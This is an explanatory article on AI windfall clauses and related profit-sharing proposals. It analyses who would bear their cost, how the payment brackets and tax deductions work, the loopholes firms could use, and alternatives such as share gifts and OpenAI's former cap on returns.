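# Windfall-clause payments by AI firms and their effects on prices and markets

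## What a windfall clause is and who might bear its cost

A windfall clause is a commitment that an AI firm makes in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large future profits, meaning profits larger than any company has yet earned. In the best-known version, the firm owes little or nothing until its annual profit passes 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of the world economy. Beyond that point, a growing share of the profit goes to causes that benefit people in general. The proposal is meant for a future in which AI makes a few companies enormously rich while many people lose their jobs or see their pay fall.

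If the payments ever came due, their cost could fall on people other than the firm's owners. A company that pays out a large sum every year could leave less for its shareholders, but it could also charge customers more, pay workers and suppliers less, or build fewer data centres than it otherwise would. The clause's designers mostly left open which of these would happen, and in what proportion.

### From a book to a contract

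The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses what might happen if machines became smarter than people. Bostrom suggested that a firm could let its shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share the rest evenly among all of humanity. Hardly any firm could expect to reach the ceiling, so the promise would cost almost nothing to make.

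For some years nobody did much with the idea. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher with legal training, said in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), that colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the clause but were unsure whether company directors, who owe duties to their shareholders, could lawfully promise the money away. O'Keefe took up that question as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, and the work grew into a full proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how a binding contract might look.

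The firm that signs the clause (the signatory) makes its promise to a distributor, which will spend the money or pass it on. Each year the parties express the signatory's profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profit, as a percentage of gross world product. A windfall function then converts that percentage into the amount the firm owes, much as income tax brackets do. The marginal obligation is the share of the next dollar of profit that the signatory must give away, and in the illustrative version it rises in steps from zero to 50%.

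That departs from Bostrom's sketch, in which a firm above the ceiling keeps none of any additional profit and so has no financial reason to earn it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted higher profits always to leave signatories better off, partly so that firms would not deliberately waste money to stay under a threshold.

On the legal question they were fairly confident, at least for companies incorporated in Delaware, as a large share of big American corporations are. Courts there give directors wide latitude and should judge a promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. The report's analogy is with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted options to Mark Zuckerberg that turned out to be worth more than $5.3 billion when exercised in 2012 and 2013. With hindsight the grant looks absurdly generous, but at the time it was probably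 reasonable. A windfall clause should pass the same test, because windfall profits are so unlikely for any given firm. (Note that this argument concerns the expected cost to shareholders at signing. It leaves open who pays if the unlikely thing happens.)

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm might sign a windfall clause to gain goodwill among customers and employees, and to reduce the risk that governments will tax it harshly or seize its assets. They cite Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

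Despite these reasons, no AI developer was publicly known to have signed a windfall clause as of December 2026. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by the start of 2025. The forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and the answer was no. A firm could have signed privately, but that would be odd because much of the benefit of signing is publicity.

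AI companies do have missions and, more recently, share pledges. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they work for the benefit of humanity (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). The nearest thing to a windfall clause is probably Anthropic's plan to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, if stockholders approve, with more at the board's discretion as the company's value rises (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also holds a large stake in the business, worth about $130 billion according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). Neither arrangement requires a firm to give away a set share of profits above a threshold. As of October, the two companies had yet to settle who would choose the beneficiaries, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are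 sketching plans*.

### The cheque and the burden

Economists use the word "incidence" for how a payment's burden is divided among customers, shareholders, workers and suppliers, regardless of who makes the payment. For example, whoever pays a tax on soft drinks may not bear its full burden.

Suppose a city charges shops 20 cents for every can they sell, and that a can used to cost $1.50. If the price goes to $1.70, customers bear the whole tax, even though they never deal with the tax office. If the price stays at $1.50, the burden is somewhere on the seller's side: the shop's owner makes less profit, or the staff get lower wages, or the bottler has to accept a lower wholesale price. Now suppose the price settles at $1.62. It has risen by 12 cents in response to a 20-cent rise in the cost of each can, and the ratio of the two, 0.6, is the pass-through rate. (Some people will also give up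 soft drinks because of the higher price. They lose something too, though it appears on no receipt.)

In standard theory, the split of a tax between buyers and sellers depends on which side can more easily switch to an alternative, regardless of whom the law names as the taxpayer. If a drink is taxed, a shop has little room to raise its price when customers are just as happy with water. The shop has less reason to absorb the tax if it could fill the same shelf with something more profitable.

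The tax affects the price because it raises the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose one more can costs the shop 90 cents. At a price of $1.50, the shop makes 60 cents on each can, so it loses 60 cents for every sale that a higher price drives away. With the tax, the marginal cost is $1.10 and the shop loses only 40 cents per lost sale, so a price rise that was a bad idea before may now be worthwhile. The shop's lease does not affect this calculation, because it costs the same however many cans the shop sells. For an AI firm, the equivalent of the extra can might be another million tokens, the small pieces of text in which firms measure and price the use of language models. Supplying them takes electricity and computing time, while last year's bill for training the model is more like the lease.

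Suppose investors have put $10 million into the company that bottles the drink and could earn 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk. They then need $800,000 a year to keep their money in the company, an amount called the normal return. If the company makes $3 million a year, the other $2.2 million is economic rent, meaning profit beyond what is needed to keep capital and effort in the business. The rent might come from a famous brand or a recipe that nobody can copy. The city could take a good part of it and the owners would still want to run the factory. If the city took so much that they got less than $800,000, they would eventually stop replacing the machines.

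At the profit levels in question, most of a windfall would probably be rent, but some of it could be the normal return that shareholders require. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income taxes, and ordinary accounts do not subtract that return. If shareholders had put $10 trillion into a firm and required 10% a year, the firm would have to earn $1 trillion a year, Bostrom's whole ceiling, before it made any rent. No firm has absorbed that much shareholder money yet, but AI is expensive, and the more capital a firm needs to earn a given profit, the less of that profit a clause can take without reducing the normal return.

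Workers might also bear some of the cost, long before any payment falls due. One of the reasons O'Keefe and colleagues give for signing is that socially minded researchers may accept lower pay from a firm they approve of. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That study compared very different firms, so a single promise about the distant future should lower wages by far less than 38%. But to the extent that the effect is real, employees would willingly be helping to fund the clause from the day the firm signed.

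### Three routes to prices

A windfall payment would raise prices most directly by raising the cost of each sale. If a firm had to give away a fixed amount for every million tokens it sold, the payment would work like the tax on cans. Marginal cost would go up, and customers would probably pay part of it. A payment set as a share of profit would, to a first approximation, leave the price unchanged. The firm owes nothing extra for a sale that adds nothing to its profit, and the price that earned it the most before the payment will usually still earn it the most afterwards. Whether customers pay more could therefore depend on whether the contract measures revenue or profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short early version of the proposal, is inconsistent on this point. Its text describes pledging a percentage of "marginal revenue", while the accompanying table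 applies the percentages to marginal profits. Profit is clearly the intended measure.

A windfall clause could also raise prices more slowly, through its effects on investment and competition. Even if a payment doesn't change prices that year, it reduces what investors can hope to gain if the firm succeeds. Some may therefore invest less, in which case the firm would build less computing capacity, and the smaller supply would make AI services more expensive a few years later than they would otherwise have been. O’Keefe and colleagues took this seriously because a firm with windfall profits would account for a significant part of the world's output, and cuts to its reinvestment could slow growth well beyond the firm. They also accepted as a "valid concern" that capital might move from signatories to rivals that hadn't signed. The effect of such a shift on prices would depend on how strong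 those rivals are.

Prices could also move because of how the money is used after it leaves the firm. In the report's worked example, the payment comes to hundreds of billions of dollars in a single year. If distributors gave that out as cash, recipients would spend much of it on food, housing, medicine and similar needs. Prices need not rise much where sellers can easily supply more. But housing in a crowded city is hard to add, so landlords there could end up with a good part of the money. Shareholders would also have spent or saved the money, so the effect on prices comes only from the difference between what they would have done with it and what the recipients do. None of this changes the firm's costs, and the affected prices may have nothing to do with AI.

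### The missing analysis

O'Keefe and colleagues knew they had not settled who would pay. They noted that existing corporate taxes seem to burden shareholders and, to a lesser extent, workers, and encouraged economists to study whether the clause would burden workers unfairly. That passage does not mention customers. They also wanted careful microeconomic analysis to be a large part of future work, and added that if bad incentives proved unavoidable, the clause "may not be a project worth pursuing".

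Soon afterwards, in the online forum discussion *FHI Report*, a commenter called Larks complained that the report had answered the weaker objection to taxing profits. Larks wrote that the usual economic case against such taxes is mainly that they discourage investment and so make everyone poorer in the long run, not how the burden falls between shareholders and workers. O'Keefe, who is not an economist, largely accepted this, replying that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent but that its benefits probably outweighed this harm.

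In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack later modeled firms that feel pressure to deploy powerful AI before it is safe, and studied how to design a clause that such firms would have reason to join. Their model addresses safety and participation, not incidence, meaning who bears the clause's cost. No study of the clause's incidence seems to have appeared since the 2020 report, though one may exist. Nobody has been able to measure the clause's effect on prices, because it has no known signatory and no payments have been made. The best available substitutes are the theory of incidence, the record of how prices changed when governments taxed profits and sales in other industries, and data on how AI markets work today.

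## How much a firm would owe

Anyone with a signatory's accounts and a figure for gross world product (GWP) could work out its windfall payment in a few minutes. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a simple formula so that the two sides would have less to argue about in court. Their illustrative windfall function has four brackets. A signatory owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profit above 10%. They offer these rates and thresholds as a proof of concept and doubt that they are the best ones.

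In their worked example, a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Its profit is about 1.9% of GWP, and it owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, an average of 9.8% of the firm's profit. The marginal rate is 20%, about twice the average, so another $1 billion of profit would add $200 million to the bill. The average shows how much money leaves the firm, but the marginal rate matters more when managers decide whether extra business is worth having, so it also matters more for any direct effect on prices. Within the 20% bracket, the gap between the two rates is widest when a firm's profit has just passed 1% of GWP, where the average is 0.9%. The average reaches 18% when profit is 10%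 of GWP.

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so the total owed never jumps. Suppose a contract instead charged 20% of all profit once a firm's profit passed 1% of GWP. In an economy of $128 trillion, roughly today's size, a firm just below that threshold would owe $11.5 billion and a firm just above it would owe $256 billion. Managers near the threshold would have a strong incentive to keep profit below it. Under the illustrative function, a signatory always keeps at least half of any extra profit, before tax.

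The 1% bracket will never raise much money, but it gives firms and distributors practice. A firm that had made small payments for years would find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound, and the distributors would have to set up their procedures while the sums were small. One per cent is also roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. It is hard to imagine any firm reaching the 50% bracket, since one with a 20% profit margin would need revenue equal to half of world output.

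### Who would owe today

The International Monetary Fund's April *World Economic Outlook* put world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and $126.3 trillion for 2026. The October forecast for 2026 is just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At that level of output, the brackets are as follows.

| Annual pre-tax profit | Marginal obligation | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
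|---|---|---|
| Up to $128 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion |
| $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | $2.3 trillion |
| Above $12.8 trillion | 50% | No upper limit |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made enough profit to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made a profit of about 0.06% of gross world product.

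The AI chipmaker Nvidia has almost certainly passed the 0.1% line since then. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that its net income was $65.3 billion in a single quarter, so it would need only $63 billion from the other three quarters to reach the line. At that quarter's pace, Nvidia would earn about $261 billion a year after tax, but the function uses profit before tax, which must be higher. If taxes took a fifth of pre-tax profit, that profit would be about $327 billion and the payment would be about $2 billion, or 0.6% of it. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft are probably over the line too, but a company with $200 billion of pre-tax profit would owe only $720 million.

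Nvidia is not an obvious signatory, however. The proposal is for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning windfall profits, and Nvidia makes most of its money selling hardware to such firms. If the only signatories were developers of AI models, a clause in force today would not cover some of the largest profits in the industry.

The specialist model developers are far below the threshold. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned stock market listing, gives the first detailed look at the company's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that was an accounting charge, and the loss from operations was only $693 million. Anthropic also reports a profit of $1.6 billion that leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts.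 It would owe nothing under any of these measures. Even if all $16.3 billion of its first-half revenue had been profit, and it had made the same profit in the second half, its total for the year would have been only about a quarter of the threshold.

OpenAI's accounts are harder to assess because its listing is still some way off. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it in 2027. OpenAI is very unlikely to owe anything, since it would need a profit about four times Anthropic's revenue at its first-half pace.

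### What to count

The drafters of a real clause would have to settle several measurement questions, and some of the answers could change what a firm owes more than the choice of rates would.

If the clause counted profit after income tax, a firm in a high-tax country would owe less than a firm with the same pre-tax profit in a low-tax one. After-tax profit is also awkward to use if the payment is deductible, because the payment and the tax bill would then each depend on the other.

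O'Keefe and colleagues count a group's profit from every source, not just from AI, so an oil company can appear in their brackets, and Apple's profit from phones would count if Apple signed. A clause limited to profit from AI might look fairer to a diversified company, but somebody would have to decide how much of the profit on a search engine or an office suite came from its AI. That decision could affect prices, because a firm that owed 20% on AI profit and nothing on other profit would have a reason to sell its model cheaply as part of a bundle and take the profit on something else.

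The illustrative function applies to each year's profits separately, so a firm with uneven profits can owe more than one that earns the same total steadily. In an economy that stays at $128 trillion, a firm that earns $1.28 trillion in each of two years owes $23 billion in total, while a firm that earns nothing in the first year and $2.56 trillion in the second owes $268 billion. AI developers may well look more like the second firm, spending heavily for years before any windfall arrives. A clause that counted cumulative profit, or let firms subtract past losses, would allow them to recover that spending first, but it would raise less money and raise it later.

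Accounting gains and losses that involve no cash could also change what a firm owes. Anthropic, for example, recorded a $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had to revalue the notes because its stock had gone up. The rise in its stock therefore led it to report an enormous loss. If a signatory in the 20% bracket took a similar charge against its pre-tax profit, its payment would fall by about $14.5 billion, even though it had spent no cash. Conversely, a firm that held shares in a successful start-up might report a large gain and owe a payment on it before selling any of the shares.

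A clause could avoid these problems by using the firm's market value instead. O'Keefe and colleagues find this option especially promising, because managers can't easily push down the share price without upsetting shareholders. They also note that a firm might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. For example, media reports before Anthropic's listing put its target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or 1.2% to 1.6% of GWP. If the clause applied the same brackets to market value, Anthropic would owe between $56 billion and $156 billion a year, when its annual revenue is running at about $33 billion and it has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Nobody has proposed using those brackets for market value, and a sensible version would have much lower rates. A firm in that position would have to pay with borrowed money, new shares or higher revenue, so customers could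 be affected long before there was any windfall to share.

How much a firm would owe also depends on how world output is measured. The figures above use market exchange rates. The IMF also values output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, and that puts world output at $222.8 trillion for 2026. By that measure, a firm could earn about $223 billion before owing anything.

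### Corporate tax on top

A signatory would normally owe corporate income tax too, and the amount depends on whether it can deduct the windfall payment. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American companies can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income. From the 2026 tax year, under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, companies can deduct only the part of their gifts above 1% of taxable income, so the most they can deduct is 9%.

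This calculation of the marginal rate assumes that the distributor qualifies as a charity, that the firm makes no other gifts, and that all of its profit is taxable in the United States at the federal rate of 21%. If the payment were fully deductible, a firm in the 20% bracket would give away 20 cents of its next dollar and pay 16.8 cents in tax on the other 80 cents, for a total of 36.8 cents. If none of the payment were deductible, the firm would pay 21 cents in tax on the whole dollar, for a total of 41 cents. Under the actual rules, the total falls between these two amounts.

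| Marginal obligation | Combined rate if fully deductible | Combined rate under 2026 US rules | Combined rate if not deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.8% | 37.0%, then 39.1% | 41% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 69.1% | 71% |

The combined rate in the 20% bracket changes when a firm's profit reaches about 1.9% of GWP, or $2.4 trillion in today's economy, because the payment then reaches 10% of profit, which is the limit on deductions. In the 50% bracket the payment is always at least 18% of profit, so the firm is always over the limit and keeps only about 31 cents of an extra dollar. In the 1% bracket the payment never exceeds the floor for deductions, so the firm deducts nothing. American companies can carry gifts above the limit forward for five years, but that is little help to a signatory that exceeds the limit every year.

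Deductibility also means that US taxpayers would fund part of the payment, even if the money were spent around the world. In the $5 trillion example, the payment falls just under the limit, and the firm could deduct about $438 billion of its $488 billion. That would cut its federal tax bill by $92 billion. The firm would have to cover the remaining $396 billion, before passing any of it on to customers through higher prices or to workers through lower pay.

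O'Keefe and colleagues saw that the two layers together might be too much. In the short early version of the proposal, they suggest drafting the clause so that it relieves firms once the combined burden passes some reasonable threshold. The full report tentatively recommends letting an appropriate new tax replace the payment, perhaps with an independent global body to judge which taxes qualify. In their view, a well-designed global tax should count but a poorly designed national one should not, a distinction that would be difficult to write into a contract decades in advance.

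### Ways around the clause

With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake each year, a signatory would look hard for ways to owe less. The simplest way would be to book the profit in a subsidiary or sister company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues say the contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the worldwide profits of everything it owns. Moving profit to a low-tax country, a standard way to reduce tax, would then not reduce the windfall payment. The firm also couldn't avoid the payment by distributing all its profit to shareholders first, because companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their liabilities, and a binding windfall payment would be a liability.

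The firm might instead sell its AI business to a company that hadn't signed. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause would apply to it too. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a case in which the clause takes two-thirds of the business's value, a larger share than their own function could produce. If the business is worth $3 trillion, shareholders would get $1 trillion by keeping it, but only $500 billion by selling it for $1.5 trillion. They should refuse anything below $3 trillion, and at that price the distributor loses nothing.

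This reply seems right for a business already worth trillions. It works less well for an early sale, when a windfall is only a remote possibility. A promising model might sell for $100 billion at that stage, too little to trigger any payment if the seller has few other profits. A buyer not bound by the clause could pay slightly more than the model was worth to the signatory, because the buyer would keep all of any windfall.

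A firm would have a similar reason to split up. In today's economy, a single firm earning 1.8% of GWP would owe about $216 billion a year, while two firms earning 0.9% each would owe about $20 billion combined. The contract would therefore need to bind successor companies as strictly as subsidiaries, and to keep adding their profits together after they separate.

Inflated costs are harder to police. The report mentions needless capital spending as a way to keep profits artificially low, and the combined rates above show how strong the incentive would be. Without a clause, a dollar of deductible spending costs shareholders 79 cents after tax. In the 20% bracket it costs them 61 to 63 cents, and in the 50% bracket only 31 cents. Owners would still lose money on spending that brought them no benefit. But a lavish headquarters or pet research project worth 40 cents on the dollar to them would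 leave them better off in the 50% bracket, though not in the 20% bracket. New data centres would lower profit more slowly, since accounts spread their cost over several years. An auditor can confirm that the firm spent the money, but would find it much harder to prove that the spending was unnecessary.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have closed every loophole. They also worry that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and could outlast the distributor in court. Their suggestions include making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI system that would help the firm win the case.

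## Paying in cash, in shares or out of sales

Under a windfall clause, a firm pays cash out of its annual profit. Companies, founders and politicians have lately shown more interest in other ways to share the gains from AI. Most of these involve giving up shares or limiting what investors can earn, while a levy would charge the firm for each sale.

| Source of the money | Who gives up what at first | Cost of one more sale |
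|---|---|---|
| Share of annual profit | Shareholders lose cash that the firm would have kept or paid to them | About the same |
| Gift of new shares | Every existing shareholder ends up with a smaller part of the firm | The same |
| Cap on returns | Investors lose whatever they would have earned above the cap | The same |
| Ownership by a foundation | Other investors own less of the firm than they otherwise would | The same |
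| Founders' pledges | Founders lose part of their own wealth | The same |
| Levy on revenue or usage | The firm loses cash on every sale | Higher |

Suppose a firm charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $4 to supply, for a profit of $6. If it has already given 5% of its shares to a public fund, 30 cents of that profit belongs to the fund and $5.70 to the other shareholders. Supplying the tokens still costs $4, and the price that earns the most profit is still best for all the shareholders. If a government instead charges the firm 50 cents for every million tokens, supplying them costs $4.50, and the firm has a reason to raise its price.

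The effect on prices depends on what the payment is tied to, not on whether the firm pays in cash or in shares. If the firm had to hand over 50 cents' worth of its own shares for every million tokens it sold, each million would still cost its owners 50 cents. A gift of shares that the firm has already made doesn't depend on later sales.

### OpenAI's cap and its foundation

OpenAI has already tried a cap on returns. In 2019 the company, until then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and limited what its investors could earn. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who had put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

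Investors who had reached the cap would have had no financial interest in further profit, a problem Bostrom's ceiling shares. But the cap seems unlikely to have raised prices, because it added nothing to the cost of a sale. The nonprofit controlled the company and would have received all the profit above the caps, so it could have kept charging the most profitable price to fund its work, or accepted less profit and charged customers less.

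The cap never limited any payout. OpenAI dropped it in October 2025, in a restructuring that took 18 months to negotiate, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. All the owners now hold the same ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the business after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

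The Foundation in effect swapped a claim on all payouts above the caps for a claim on about a quarter of all payouts. This is better for the Foundation if the company does fairly well and much worse if there is a windfall. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the Foundation had no other claim. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but would receive only $1.3 trillion from the stake.

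OpenAI also gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which makes up for some of this. The Foundation gets significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more shares the higher the price is above that mark. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a value of $500 billion for the whole business, so a tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares in the meantime. Like a windfall clause, the warrant pays only if the company succeeds on an extreme scale. The other shareholders would bear the cost, because the Foundation's new shares would dilute their stakes.

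Economists and investors call this shrinkage dilution, but it doesn't always cost the existing owners anything. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before its funding round in early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company then sold $122 billion of new shares, which brought its value to $852 billion. If the Foundation still had 26% before the round and bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen to about 22% but would still have been worth about $190 billion, because the company now had another $122 billion in cash. Owners lose from dilution when the company issues shares for less than they are worth, and they lose most when it gives them away.

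A foundation can't spend shares either. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, notes that much of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper. In March the Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), less than 1% of what its stake was worth in October 2025. To give much more, it would have to sell shares or wait for dividends. Selling shares brings in money from other investors, and dividends come out of profit the company has already made, so neither adds to the cost of supplying AI.

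### A stake for the public

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a financial stake in growth from AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces it, describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory". By July, the *Financial Times* was reporting that the company had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*.

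Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Reports differ on the size of OpenAI's contribution, with Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* giving a range of 1% to 5%.

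If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, all its owners would contribute in proportion to their holdings. At October 2025 ownership percentages, employees and investors would give up about $20 billion of the $42.6 billion, Microsoft about $11.5 billion and the OpenAI Foundation about $11 billion. (Investors who joined in 2026 would bear part of each amount.) So roughly a quarter of the gift to the American public would come from the Foundation, a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. A single shareholder could instead donate shares it already owned, and the other owners would lose nothing.

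A gift of shares also differs from the US government's deal with the chipmaker Intel, in which the government acquired 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. Issuing new shares dilutes the other owners, who get something in return if the government pays a fair price but nothing if the shares are a gift.

A 5% stake and a windfall clause would pay the public at very different times. The fund would get 5% of whatever the company paid out, starting with the first dollar, while a firm owes almost nothing under O'Keefe's illustrative windfall function until its profit reaches 1% of GWP. If OpenAI paid out all of its profit, and leaving taxes aside, the stake would bring in more each year than the clause at profits below about $1.6 trillion, and less above that.

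The 5% plan may come to nothing. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary", and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. A week after the first reports, Altman said in a television interview that they contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) cited a newspaper report that Altman had privately denied having such a plan. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that President Trump had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in June as companies in which the government might take stakes, although Anthropic was staying out of it. Asked about the idea again in October, Trump said "I might." Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await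 State Pension Funds* noted that the proposals for a public stake had still not been carried out at the end of that month.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more of AI companies. Altman told him that the public should have equity but that 50% was too much, according to Fortune (2026). In June Sanders introduced a bill that uses the 50% figure. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, on every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including makers of computing infrastructure and advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business, so that the public got a stake only in that part. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion.

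Like a 5% gift, this tax would not change the cost of one more sale for a company far above the threshold. But suppose a start-up just below the threshold is worth $4 billion and has AI sales of $199 million a year. Another $1 million of sales would cost its owners $2 billion in stock, so they would have a strong reason to turn customers away or raise prices until sales fell. This could continue long after the first round of the tax, because new companies would keep reaching the threshold. A bill that took a share only of the value above some level would avoid the problem.

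The Sanders fund would also have votes, and Sanders wants the commission that runs it to use them to block decisions that hurt the public. Those votes could affect prices even if the cost of supplying AI stayed the same. An owner with half the votes might prefer cheaper AI to higher profits. But a fund that owned half of every large AI company would gain little when one cut its prices to take customers from another, so it might not encourage such price cuts. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a fund that actively managed large stakes in several competing AI firms could face antitrust problems. In their own version of a share payment, the distributor would hold non-voting shares.

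A fund that holds shares also needs cash to pay people. Sanders proposes an annual payout of 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion on a $7 trillion fund. Cameron objects that technology companies pay very small dividends and that 5% is about ten times the usual rate. If the shares yielded 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion in dividends and have to sell shares to raise the other $315 billion every year. It could instead use its votes to make the companies pay higher dividends. But the owners of the other half of the shares would be entitled to the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion, and they would have that much less for research and data centres.

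Norway, a favourite example in this debate, invests oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world, and its fund has grown to more than $2 trillion (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norway therefore relies less on oil than it otherwise would. By contrast, an American fund made up of donated AI shares would lose value whenever the AI industry did, unless it sold many of the shares and bought other assets.

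Altman proposed a more gradual transfer in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain size would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's first payment would be about $21 billion. Existing shareholders would keep 97.5% of their stake each year, leaving them with about 78% of it after ten years and half after about 27 years.

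This levy wouldn't depend directly on sales, and an extra dollar of profit would still leave the company's owners better off, so the company would have no obvious reason to change its prices in the short run. But unlike a clause that applies only to enormous profits, the levy would also take part of the normal return. Investors who needed 8% a year would need the company to return about 10.8% before the levy, so projects returning between 8% and 10.8% would no longer be worth funding. A company without profits could at least pay in shares rather than find the cash.

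### Founders, levies and public assets

Founders can give away their wealth without involving the company. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of theirs. *Forbes* estimated at the time that each had about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth roughly $21 billion in total.

That figure is badly out of date because it leaves out funding talks that reportedly valued Anthropic at $350 billion, nearly twice its previous valuation of $183 billion. By June the company was worth $965 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). If the founders' wealth had risen in line with the company's value since the $183 billion valuation, the pledges would be worth about $109 billion. The true number is probably lower, because Anthropic has since sold new shares, which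 reduced the founders' stake.

Only the founders would bear the cost of their pledges, whereas Anthropic's plan to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund would cost all its stockholders something. At a valuation of $965 billion, that 5% would be worth about $48 billion, perhaps less than half as much as the founders' pledges. Neither the pledges nor the gift of shares would raise Anthropic's cost of answering another customer's question.

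Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI firms, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). The effect of such taxes on prices would depend heavily on what was taxed. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so a tax on operating profit would have raised nothing. A 3% tax on its $16.3 billion of revenue would have cost it $489 million, with tax due on every sale, including those that lost money.

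In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would receive part of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. Electricity is the clearest case. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied for grid connections, though some are probably speculative or duplicates, and even Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up part of its future profit to be connected several years earlier.

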